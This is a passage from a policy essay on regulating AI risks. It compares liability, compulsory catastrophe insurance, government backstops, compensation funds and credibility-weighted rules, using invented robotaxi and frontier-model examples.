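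A legislature could limit the work by listing a few judged hazards and leaving everything else to ordinary law, much as SB 53 does with its three kinds of conduct. With two listed hazards per product, the 72 decisions fall to 24. But a hazard that nobody thought to list would get the lighter rules by default, however poorly understood it was. The Basel rules for banks have the opposite default, since a risk factor without enough price data gets the heavier treatment.

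### A fleet with fifty claims

Two invented cases show why someone might believe premise 2. In the first, a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles a year and faces 50 injury claims of $50,000 each. Its expected loss is

50 × $50,000 = $2.5 million a year,

or 2.5 cents a mile. An improvement that prevented a fifth of the injuries would be worth $0.5 million a year. If better sensor cleaning achieved this for $300,000 a year, the company should buy it, and if it cost $700,000, the claims alone wouldn't justify it.

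Fifty claims is a fairly small record, so the true average could plausibly be from 37 to 66 a year. That puts the value of the improvement between $370,000 and $660,000. The company would still make the right decision at either value.

Another advantage of liability here is that nobody has to prove the improvement works. A fall from 50 claims to 40 could easily be luck, so a regulator who wanted proof from claims before approving the new equipment might wait for years. A company that pays its own claims keeps the savings in the meantime. If prior approval took three months, two or three more people would be injured while the company waited, though approval might also catch some harmful updates.

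Some evidence suggests that liability and insurance reduce frequent, well-recorded accidents. After American law made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers with much of the decline, though machinery and working conditions also changed during that period. A study of American drivers that Trout cites elsewhere provides more direct evidence. Drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once monitored.

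Making companies pay for every injury also has a cost. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers, and that customers end up paying for both. If health insurance already covered $20,000 of each claim against the fleet, customers would pay an extra $1 million a year, twice what the safety improvement saves. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, even if it makes products safer.

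### A $10 billion loss with no record

In the second case, an AI model might cause a single loss of $10 billion. Estimates of the yearly chance of this loss range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would remove the hazard.

| Yearly chance | Expected loss a year | Is the safeguard worth $20 million a year? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | No, it costs 20 times what it saves |
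| 1 in 500 | $20 million | It breaks even |
| 1 in 50 | $200 million | Yes, it saves ten times what it costs |

Whether the safeguard passes depends on which estimate the regulator believes. Waiting for a loss record wouldn't help, because by the rule of three it would take 1,500 years without a loss to show that the annual chance was below 1 in 500.

Liability does badly in this case because the developer can't lose more than its assets, whatever damage it does. Suppose those assets are worth $1 billion. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's own expected cost is only $10 million, so it won't spend $20 million on the safeguard. Lawyers call someone who can't pay for the harm they cause *judgment-proof*, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed the effect with a model of accidents. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds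 that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets bigger.

But the judgment-proof problem comes from the size of the loss, not from ignorance about its probability. If engineers knew that the chance was 1 per cent, the developer would still refuse to buy the safeguard. Liability can also work without a loss record. A start-up with a new flight-booking chatbot has no claims history, but its mistakes cost a few hundred dollars each, customers notice them, and the company can afford to pay. The two invented cases differ in both the size of the loss and the evidence about it, so comparing them doesn't show that measurement is what matters.

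Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A loss record bears on the first, because officials can learn from it something that only the company might otherwise know, but it doesn't settle the other three.

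These four considerations often conflict when applied to AI. A frontier developer knows far more about its model than any official does, which favours liability, but it couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, which favours rules. An employer could afford to compensate the people its CV-screening tool wrongly rejects, but few of them will sue. That is a good reason for rules that apply before the tool is used, and it would still be a good reason if researchers measured the wrongful rejections precisely.

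In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack knowledge, and liability is too weak when companies escape lawsuits or can't pay, so each can partly correct the other. This counts against a strict version of premise 2. A weaker version survives, in which liability is the main tool for losses that are well recorded and that companies can pay for, and prior rules are the main tool for other losses.

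Noema proposes using punitive damages to make liability work for uninsurable harms. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes a version in which courts would add these damages when an actual harm was related to one too large to insure. If a model caused $1 million of damage in an incident that could have been 10,000 times worse, the court could charge the developer for the risk of the larger disaster while the developer still had money. Trout objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way, that suitable incidents may be hard to find, and that juries would have to guess how closely the incident was related to the disaster. That guess is much the same as the probability estimate that nobody could supply in the first place.

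### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

The proposal assigns compulsory insurance to measured risks, but Trout argues that compulsory insurance does more good for catastrophic ones. Companies already lose customers and face lawsuits over frequent small failures, and an insurer covering those can sell cheap policies and wait for loss data. An insurer that might have to pay out $2 billion has to work out beforehand how a disaster could happen, inspect the developer and insist on safeguards.

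Pollution insurance gives this some support. In the studies Trout collects, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for large accidents such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful. But pollution from a leaking tank is much easier to recognise and trace than most harm from AI, so insurers may find it harder to repeat that success with AI.

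Trout would require only a few frontier developers to buy cover, and only for named catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the use of AI in biological weapons. Each would need about $2 billion of cover or more from an insurer with a strong credit rating. He would not let a developer use a captive insurer that it alone owned, because such an insurer has little independence. Insurers told him that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects nobody to sell cover much above $500 million, so developers would have to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to make insurance companies share the risk.

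In the second invented case, a developer with $1 billion would voluntarily buy the $20 million safeguard only if the yearly chance of disaster were above 2 per cent. If it had to carry $2 billion of insurance, it and its insurer would together have $3 billion to lose, and the safeguard would be worth buying to them at any chance above about 0.67 per cent. For society as a whole, it is worth buying above 0.2 per cent. Compulsory insurance would therefore close much of the gap between the developer's threshold and society's, but if the chance were 0.5 per cent, the developer might still need a direct order to install the safeguard.

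A developer that couldn't legally release a model without catastrophe insurance would need an insurer's permission, and the insurer would decide by inspecting the model and judging what might go wrong. Compulsory catastrophe insurance is therefore closer to a privately run licence than to ordinary car insurance, which is priced from loss records. Trout's argument shows that insurance can be useful when risks have to be judged, but not that the same kind of insurance suits both judged and measured risks.

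It also depends on other laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks unless they are liable for the harm. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. An insurer facing only that penalty would have little reason to inspect anything. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) does not claim that clear liability and compulsory insurance could fully replace regulation.

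### Premiums that don't reward safety

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would make AI safer at all. In 2012 the American government hoped that cyber insurers would discover which precautions worked and reward customers for taking them. Schwarcz and Wolff say that mostly didn't happen. Insurers sent out long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether the company had set it up properly. They then based most premiums on the customer's revenue and industry.

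A premium based on revenue gives a careful company no discount. Suppose two AI developers have the same revenue and each pays $100 million for cover. If one spends another $20 million on safety, its premium stays the same, and the insurer gets most of the benefit from any disaster avoided. Insurance could also make it harder to learn from accidents. Cyber insurers often provide lawyers after an attack, and those lawyers sometimes keep investigators' findings out of written reports in case someone uses them in court.

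Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and often refuse to cover companies without basic protections, such as two-step login. Disclosure laws have also made it harder for companies to hide breaches. He adds that even a crude premium is useful if it rises with the scale of a company's activity, because it makes developers pay something now for risks they would otherwise ignore.

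Both sides agree that insurers would struggle to tell a safe developer from a slightly less safe one. A premium based on scale would slow careful and careless developers equally. That may be worthwhile if all of them are moving too fast, but it would give no developer a reason to improve its safeguards. Requiring particular safeguards as a condition of cover seems more promising, although insurers would first have to know which ones work.

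Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules made in advance are likely to change companies' behaviour much, and they would start with reporting, audits and tests. They concede that regulators would face many of the same problems as insurers, so their case is stronger on the limits of insurance than on how well regulators would do. It supports the proposal in one respect, since they expect insurers to build reasonably reliable models of driverless car crashes but to fail with most risks from generative AI.

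### State backstops

Somebody has to pay for losses that private insurers can't cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance without exceeding its capacity. For larger losses, the report expects governments to provide most of the cover, perhaps alongside a mutual insurer owned by AI developers and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

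The usual model is American nuclear power. Insurers wouldn't cover reactors at a price electricity companies could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today a reactor's owner buys private insurance, all owners contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, and Congress decides how to pay for anything beyond their contributions. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for AI and introduce it in stages. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model.

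CSIS itself points out that the nuclear case is well defined. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and supervised by one agency. An AI model can run in thousands of companies at once, and if its developer has published the weights, nobody has a full list of those companies. Cyber insurers have asked for a government backstop at various times without getting one, partly because it wasn't clear which attacks the government would treat as catastrophic or what it would want from insurers in return.

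A free backstop would also subsidize risk. In the second invented case, the developer and its insurer can pay $3 billion, and the state would pay the remaining $7 billion. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the backstop is worth $70 million a year. A government could charge for it, but the correct fee is anywhere from $0.7 million to $140 million, depending on the probability. Nuclear fees were calculated without estimating that probability. Each was a fixed amount multiplied by the plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

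In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes setting the fee by surveying experts. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the programme and pay the fee for each training run. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the chance of each disaster and predict how others would answer. They would earn a bonus for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If experts expected 20 per cent of the group to put the chance above 1 in 500, and 35 per cent did, those 35 per cent would earn the bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same. Trout would also consider leaving out a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, because it has an obvious reason to give a low number.

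If the surveyed experts put the chance of the $10 billion hazard at 1 in 1,000, the developer would pay a fee of $10 million a year instead of buying the $20 million safeguard. At 1 in 200, the fee would be $50 million and the safeguard would be cheaper. So the developer's decision would still depend on an estimate that nobody can check against losses. The scheme may get experts to give honest opinions, but it can't make those opinions accurate, and Trout says the scheme needs more testing.

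### Compensation funds

A compensation fund pays victims from a common pool, often without requiring them to prove who was at fault. This could help people harmed by AI, who may be unable to discover which model caused the harm or which of several companies was responsible. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers funds for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as possible templates.

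However, funds do little to prevent accidents. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout considers this the worst arrangement for encouraging care, and reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Tran also questions its fairness when taxpayers provide the money. They have a reason to share the risks of vaccination because widespread vaccination protects everyone, but it is less clear why they should pay for the risks of a private company's AI model. A levy on developers would better answer that objection.

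A fund would therefore supplement prior rules on judged risks, since it compensates people after those rules have failed. It is less necessary for measured risks such as ordinary robotaxi crashes, because victims can usually claim from the company's insurer.

### What separate rules add to a severity scale

Severity explains much of the difference between the two invented cases, so a law could simply become stricter as the worst plausible harm increases. Premise 4 needs an example of two equally severe hazards that a regulator should still treat differently.

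Suppose two systems could each cause a $10 billion loss, and a $20 million safeguard would prevent it in either case. Engineers know the first system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the loss each year. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so the safeguard isn't worth buying, and further study wouldn't change that decision. For the second system, the regulator thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50, and a $2 million test would show which is right.

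Without the test, the second system's expected loss is about $100 million a year, so the regulator should require the safeguard at a cost of $20 million. With the test, there is an even chance that the regulator will still need the safeguard and an even chance that it can accept an expected loss of $1 million instead. The average cost for the first year is

(½ × $20 million) + (½ × $1 million) + $2 million = $12.5 million,

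which saves $7.5 million. A severity scale would miss this difference, because it would demand the same things of both systems.

Any real test would separate the possibilities less cleanly, so it would be worth less. But the example shows that separate rules can do better at making companies produce evidence that could change a decision. It supports testing and reporting requirements more directly than licences or bans.

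### Objections to sorting by evidence

Knowing the size of a risk doesn't make it acceptable. Smoking is one of the best-measured hazards, and few people would regulate it lightly for that reason. A supporter of separate rules can reply that measurement should determine which tools the law uses, not how much harm it allows. A legislature could set a very low limit on robotaxi injuries, or keep its ban on discrimination even if discrimination could be measured well. This is a good reply, but it means companies couldn't expect lighter rules just because they had good data.

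Someone who still thinks severity matters more could use severity to decide whether a company must do anything before release, and the quality of the evidence to decide what the company must do. The owner of a dangerous but well-understood system would have to show by calculation that the system met a target. The developer of a poorly understood one would have to pay for tests and outside checks. This gives severity the larger role and requires officials to judge two things instead of one.

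Another alternative, besides severity, is a scheme by Louis Pauly, described by Tran, that sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly people must respond. A financial crash and slow environmental damage could cost the same amount, but neither a severity scale nor a loss record would show that officials have days to deal with the first and decades to deal with the second.

Any rule that rewarded a long record would put newcomers at a disadvantage. A start-up whose robotaxis were as safe as the fleet in the first case, but drove only a million miles a year, would take a century to reach 50 claims, so established companies might lobby for a high data threshold. The remedy is to let companies without a record operate but pay more for insurance. Regulators could let the start-up begin with the industry's average rate, give its own record more weight as that record became more credible,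 and limit the size of its fleet for a time. Even at three times the normal premium of 2.5 cents a mile, insurance would cost the start-up $75,000 a year instead of $25,000, which is small compared with the cost of developing a driverless car.

That remedy works less well for frontier models, where no industry average exists for the worst harms. Trout expects that if insurers refused to cover those harms, the largest companies would insure themselves, while smaller ones would go without cover or pay exorbitant prices. A mutual insurer could help the smaller companies if the law required it to admit them on fair terms.

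### Hiding data and rushing to collect it

Companies already have reasons to hide failures, since publicity brings lawsuits and drives away customers. The proposal could add another, because a company whose incident count was about to exceed a performance target might stop looking for incidents or define them more narrowly. Companies kept most cyberattacks secret unless a law required them to report the attacks, and Congress didn't pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, two decades after California passed its first data breach law.

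Regulators could make reporting compulsory, but the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be large enough to deter companies. If reporting an injury costs a company $50,000 and regulators discover one hidden injury in ten, the penalty must exceed $500,000 for reporting to be cheaper on average. Regulators could also apply the stricter rules whenever data were missing, so that a company gained nothing by failing to collect them. Audits would still be necessary, because a company that reports only its minor incidents can produce a record that looks complete.

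The opposite danger is that a company would deploy a system widely just to build up the record it needed for lighter rules. This is speculative for AI developers, but Trout notes that insurers may do something similar by underpricing cover in a new market, partly to collect loss data faster than their competitors. A robotaxi company that needed a record of 100 million miles might fill a city with cars before it knew how safe they were. If the cars caused two injury claims per million miles instead of the expected 0.5, they would injure about 200 people before the company qualified, 150 more than expected.

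Regulators could prevent most of that harm by releasing the mileage in stages. After the first 10 million miles, the company would have about 20 claims instead of the expected five. A fleet as safe as expected would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of that many claims, so the regulator could stop the expansion there. For a catastrophe that might happen once in 500 years, the first stage would almost certainly pass without incident whether or not the model was as safe as expected, so a developer shouldn't be able to earn lighter rules for that hazard by giving the model to more people.

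## The objection that no principled dividing line exists

Under separate rules, someone has to decide which AI risks are measured and which are judged. Premise 3 assumes that officials can do this at a tolerable cost, but some critics deny that there is any real difference between the two. Some think every probability is a judgement, while others point out that every loss record depends on how someone grouped the cases. Critics also object that measurability comes in degrees, and that the law changes which risks have records. An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

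### All probability is judgement

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms most of Ellsberg's subjects broke, supplied the mathematics behind this objection. Suppose an official can win $1,000 by betting either that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a power grid next year or that she will draw a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. If she prefers to bet on the attack when the urn holds 9 red balls, and on the urn when it holds 11, she is treating the chance of an attack as about 1 per cent. Savage proved that people whose choices follow his axioms act as if they had a single probability for each event. One axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Another requires people choosing between two options to ignore any outcome the options share. None of the axioms concerns where a probability came from, so a probability based on a hunch has the same standing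 as one based on 10,000 insurance claims.

According to SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, economists started from premises they took to define rationality and deduced that subjective probabilities exist. On that view, an official who says she has no probability for an attack is being irrational. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty for this reason, writing "I do not believe it is valid". *De Finetti on Uncertainty* notes that the distinction also disappears on the view, associated with Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey, that probability is a person's degree of belief.

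The objection has some force against regulators who refuse to estimate the probability of a loss. In the earlier example, a regulator who says nobody knows the chance of the $10 billion loss, but still requires the $20 million safeguard, is acting as if the yearly chance were above 0.2 per cent.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that people's choices imply probabilities but denies that this rules out Knightian uncertainty. His two Labradors make choices about cars, strangers and odd noises. An observer could work out probabilities from those choices, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know how dangerous cars are. He also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on that number.

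Sunstein concedes that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that a range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it even without knowing which value in that range is most likely. So it makes sense to check whether the decision would change within the range before arguing about what kind of probability is available.

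Some statisticians and philosophers use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent an opinion as a set of numbers, such as those from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. If a safeguard pays for itself at some of these probabilities but not at others, the evidence doesn't settle the decision, and the regulator needs another reason for it. Critics reply that the ends of the range are no easier to justify than a single number.

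The width of a range also doesn't show whether a risk is measured. When a rate of injury claims is estimated from only two claims, the top of the range is thirty times the bottom. The range for the middle half of the AI experts in the extinction tournament isn't much wider, at 0.25 to 12 per cent, where the top is 48 times the bottom. But more driving would narrow the range for injury claims, while surveying more experts might not narrow the one for extinction.

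Savage's own theory can express this difference. Suppose two analysts disagree about a robotaxi fleet. One expects 4 injury crashes per million miles and the other expects 0.1, and each gives that opinion the same weight as 10 million miles of driving. Both then see about 180 crashes in 271 million miles, roughly Waymo's record. Their new estimates are

(40 + 180)/281 ≈ 0.78 and (1 + 180)/281 ≈ 0.64.

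The first two analysts' estimates began forty-fold apart and now differ by about a fifth. Suppose two other analysts disagree about the rate of a catastrophe. One starts with an opinion equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 50 years, and the other with an opinion equivalent to having seen one in 10,000 years. After four years without a catastrophe, their estimates are one in 54 years and one in 10,004 years. The gap between them has narrowed only from 200-fold to 185-fold.

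All four analysts have probabilities in Savage's sense, but only the robotaxi record has made the robotaxi analysts' starting opinions nearly irrelevant. A law could count a risk as measured if informed people with very different initial estimates should reach similar ones after seeing the record. A bad software update could still make both robotaxi analysts wrong.

A shared record also gives people a way to challenge a decision, which helps officials meet the demand for justification that Narayanan and Kapoor make in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A robotaxi company that disputes its crash rate can count the crashes again and check the mileage, while a developer that disputes a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe can offer little more than another opinion. Even if Savage was right that rational people have a probability for everything, officials can't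 defend all of those probabilities equally well.

### Can speculation produce a measurement?

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a regular procedure for estimating the probabilities of AI disasters that have never happened. They think the problem goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because nobody has yet imagined many of the possible disasters. They model the procedure on a questionnaire about terrorism that the American government sends to insurers. In the 2024 version, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind.

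For AI, one team would write a detailed story about a disaster, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate the disaster's probability and cost. An agency would combine these figures with estimates from real incidents, publish the result and commission another story.

Each story's contribution to the expected yearly loss is its estimated probability multiplied by its estimated loss. If underwriters give a $10 billion disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, it adds $10 million. If analysts who don't use the procedure have only a 20 per cent chance of thinking of that disaster, their estimates will be $8 million lower on average. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates. The proof therefore shows that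 analysts who skip the procedure will arrive at lower estimates, but not that those estimates are less accurate.

The authors also consider errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but they assume these errors average out to zero. If every underwriter's figures were ten times too high, more rounds of the exercise wouldn't reveal it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without an observed catastrophe "there is no reality check".

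The terrorism questionnaire is a better precedent for estimating losses than probabilities. Insurers answering it mainly report losses, which they can calculate from the buildings and workers they cover in the affected area. In an AI version, they would also have to estimate how often the disaster would happen.

Adding up the stories' probabilities can also count the same risk more than once. Fifty stories with a 1 in 10,000 chance each per year would give a total of about 0.5 per cent a year. But suppose forty of them are variations on one attack, and the underwriters estimated the chance of that attack in general each time. Then there are only eleven separate disasters, and the total is about 0.11 per cent. Writing more variations on the same attack could therefore make AI look about four and a half times as dangerous, even though no new risk had been found.

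The result is therefore a judged risk, though the judgement is probably better than a single expert's. Underwriters who didn't write a frightening story may find it easier to give it a very low probability. A detailed story can also show where a safeguard would have prevented the disaster. Carpenter and colleagues warn against imposing the strictest rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world. A law that treated the underwriters' figure as a measurement would be equally unwise, because developers could then qualify for lighter rules by commissioning stories.

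### Every record depends on a choice of cases

Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that redefining probability does not remove the problem of choosing a reference class. He finds versions of the problem in the main rivals to the frequency definition of probability, including the view that probability is personal belief, although people usually treat it as a difficulty only for the frequency definition. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) similarly argues that in medicine, calling a probability a doctor's degree of belief does not solve the real problem of deciding what information to base it on.

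On one rival account, people should assign equal probabilities to all possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. Dividing the future into "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" then gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, but dividing it into biological attack, cyber-attack, loss of control and no catastrophe gives 75 per cent. Sunstein rejects the rule as essentially arbitrary.

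Loss records can seem arbitrary in the same way. The table shows an invented robotaxi fleet whose crash rate depends on which driving an analyst counts. The last column gives the range of true rates that fit the record at the 95 per cent level.

| Driving counted | Million miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.46–0.77 |
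| City centre | 30 | 36 | 1.20 | 0.84–1.66 |
| City centre at night | 8 | 14 | 1.75 | 0.96–2.94 |
| City centre on wet nights | 0.5 | 2 | 4.00 | 0.48–14.4 |
| City centre on wet nights, latest software | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0–60 |

If the law allowed one injury crash per million miles, the company would be within the limit for all its driving combined, over it for city-centre driving, and within it again for wet nights with the latest software. A critic could fairly ask which of these three crash rates is the fleet's measured risk.

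The evidence strongly supports a separate rate for the city centre. If driving there were no more dangerous than elsewhere, about 18 of the 60 crashes should have happened there. In fact 36 did, and the chance of that many or more would be less than one in 100,000, so 0.60 is the wrong rate for city-centre driving. The case for separating nights is much weaker. About 10 of the 36 city-centre crashes should have happened at night if darkness made no difference. There were 14, and that many or more would happen by luck about 7 per cent of the time. Two crashes on wet nights are too few to support any conclusion. On this record, a regulator deciding whether the fleet may expand in the city centre should use a rate of 1.20 and keep collecting data on darkness and rain.

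Regulators should choose the groups before seeing the results. If a company tries 20 irrelevant ways of dividing its trips and counts a difference as real when luck would produce it only 5 per cent of the time, it has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can also reduce the problem when people predict many cases at once, although they can't identify the right class for a single case. Suppose the company predicts 0.60 crashes per million miles in the city centre and its insurer predicts 1.20. Over the next 30 million miles there, the company would expect 18 crashes and the insurer 36. The actual count would probably show which had chosen the better class.

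Narayanan and Kapoor list three classes of past events that people have tried using to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI: animal extinctions, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. No series of new cases will show which class is the best guide. For car accidents, they suggest that using a different set of past data might change an estimate by 20 per cent. They describe the contrast between car accidents and extinction as a matter of degree, which raises the objection that no principled line separates risks that can be measured from loss records from those that cannot.

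### Measurability is a matter of degree

Suppose a law treats a fleet's risk as measured once it has 100 injury claims. The likely error in the fleet's claim rate is about 19.7 per cent with 99 claims and 19.5 per cent with 101. The critic asks why two fleets should face different laws when regulators know their risks almost equally well. Moving the threshold to 200 claims would create the same problem there.

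The objection is a good argument against a sharp natural boundary, but it doesn't show that there is no difference between risks that can be measured from loss records and risks that can't. A fleet with 1,000 claims has a likely error of about 6 per cent, while a model that has never caused a catastrophe has no record of catastrophes from which to calculate one. A law can treat these two cases differently even if it has to handle the cases between them by convention.

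Conventional cut-offs are common. People don't suddenly mature when they turn eighteen, but a fixed voting age costs less to administer and is harder to abuse than having officials assess each voter's maturity. An age limit is also fair partly because nearly everyone below it will eventually reach it. But a small or very safe company might never reach a threshold of 100 injury claims, which is another reason to count miles instead.

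Whether a cut-off is fair also depends on how much changes at the line. If a company with 99 claims pays $1.1 million a year in compliance costs and one with 101 pays $1 million, an arbitrary line does little harm. If the first company can't operate at all, it has a serious complaint. A regulator can reduce the problem by phasing duties in or letting a company near the line present other evidence. Such exceptions take time and give companies something to lobby for, so they make more sense when a lot is at stake.

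A harder problem is that measurability has several parts. CV-screening tools lack recorded losses, while a robotaxi fleet may have complete records from software it no longer uses. A single count of claims or miles wouldn't reveal both problems. A fair test would need a few separate minimum requirements, such as complete reporting and evidence that past cases resemble current ones. Officials can check most of these, but they will need some judgement to decide whether the cases are similar enough.

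### The line moves as records appear

In the earlier example, a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 500 applicants a year and nobody makes a claim. Suppose a new law requires employers to tell applicants when software rejected them and why. If a tenth of the wronged applicants then claim compensation, there will be 50 claims a year and 250 after five years. The square-root rule would give that record a credibility of about 0.48. The tool is as harmful as before, but its risk can now be partly measured from claims.

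A critic can use this example to argue that the proposal is circular, because it would base legal rules on the available records, which depend partly on the law. Carpenter and colleagues give some support to the claim that records depend on the law. They point out that medicine took over a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let researchers count harm from drugs. Doctors and regulators helped make side effects countable.

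A classification that changes for good reasons can still be meaningful. When regulators allow pharmacies to sell a medicine without a prescription after years of safe use, this doesn't show that the original restriction was arbitrary. Sunstein describes the movement from ignorance to uncertainty to risk as, in important ways, "the arc of human history". If risks move between categories, the law needs a way to review their classification.

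A review every two years might suit hiring tools, but it would be too infrequent for AI agents. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold between reviews. Regulators would also need to review a risk when something important changed, such as a robotaxi company moving onto freeways or a developer giving a model access to customers' bank accounts. They would sometimes have to move a risk from the measured category back to the judged one.

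The duty to report should be the same on both sides of the line. If companies could stop reporting once their risks counted as measured, the loss record would end and the classification would soon be out of date.

Another response to a moving line is to wait for better data before regulating. Sunstein notes that official guidance for American agencies, in force until 2023, suggested considering this when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs. He adds that agencies usually can't calculate whether delay is worthwhile, because they would need the information they are waiting for. Adopting rules with a fixed review date avoids that calculation, though companies won't recover what they have spent on compliance if the regulator later relaxes the rules. Some hazards will also never have a loss record if the rules work. Twenty years without an AI-assisted biological attack might mean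 that the danger was small or that the precautions were good.

### A sliding scale in place of a line

Regulators could avoid choosing between two categories by applying credibility weighting directly. The regulator would calculate a rate for each company as

Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × cautious assumption,

where Z is the credibility of the company's own record. Suppose a robotaxi company has observed 1 injury crash per million miles, the regulator's cautious assumption is 4, and the law lets each company drive only as far as would produce 20 expected injury crashes a year.

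| Z | Calculation | Rate used | Miles allowed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 4 | 3.88 | 5.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 | 2.5 | 8 million |
| 1 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 4 | 1 | 20 million |

No single claim or mile makes much difference, so the complaint about companies just above and below a threshold largely disappears. A company whose record is better than assumed also benefits from reporting more of it. Z should depend on miles rather than crashes, for the same reason that a threshold should. If Z = w/(w + 50), where *w* is millions of miles driven, Z is about 0.04 after 2 million miles and 0.5 after 50 million.

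The limit in this example may be too strict. A company that began with 2 million miles and then drove as far as the rule allowed would need about eight years to reach a Z of 0.5. A regulator who wanted evidence sooner would have to accept more expected injuries in the early years.

Insurance supervisors already use a rule of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), insurers can replace certain standard figures in their capital calculations with figures based partly on their own data. British insurers follow much the same rule in the PRA Rulebook, which the country's Prudential Regulation Authority maintains. One of these figures describes how much an insurer's losses vary relative to its premiums. An insurer with permission calculates it as

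c × own estimate × √((T + 1)/(T − 1)) + (1 − c) × standard figure,

where *c* is the credibility factor and *T* is the number of years of data. The square root increases the insurer's own estimate when its record is short. Suppose an insurer has five years of data, its own estimate is 6 per cent, the standard figure is 10 per cent and *c* is 0.4. The square root is about 1.22, so the result is about 8.9 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent without that adjustment.

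The conditions on the data meet several of the critics' objections in practice. An insurer needs at least five consecutive years of data that represent the risk it will face over the next 12 months. Under the PRA Rulebook, it can use other companies' data only if their business is similar and enough statistical evidence shows that their losses follow a similar pattern. If it can't show that one permitted method is more accurate than another, it must use the one with the most conservative result. Once it has permission to use its own figure, it can't go back to the standard one, so it can't switch whenever that would save money.

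Five years of data would be very hard to require for AI, because a developer may replace its model several times in that period. The insurance rule also adjusts an amount of money. A regulator can set a levy, an insurance requirement or a fleet limit anywhere on a scale, but it must either approve or refuse the publication of a model's weights. For such decisions, it would still need a cut-off, even if it used the sliding scale to calculate the risk.

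### Who sets the cautious assumption

When Z is small, the cautious assumption determines almost all of a company's calculated rate. If the regulator doubled the assumption from 4 to 8, the calculated rate for a company with a Z of 0.04 would rise from 3.88 to 7.72. If the company instead halved its own crash rate, its calculated rate would fall only to 3.86. A new company would therefore gain more by lobbying the regulator than by improving its cars, at least at first.

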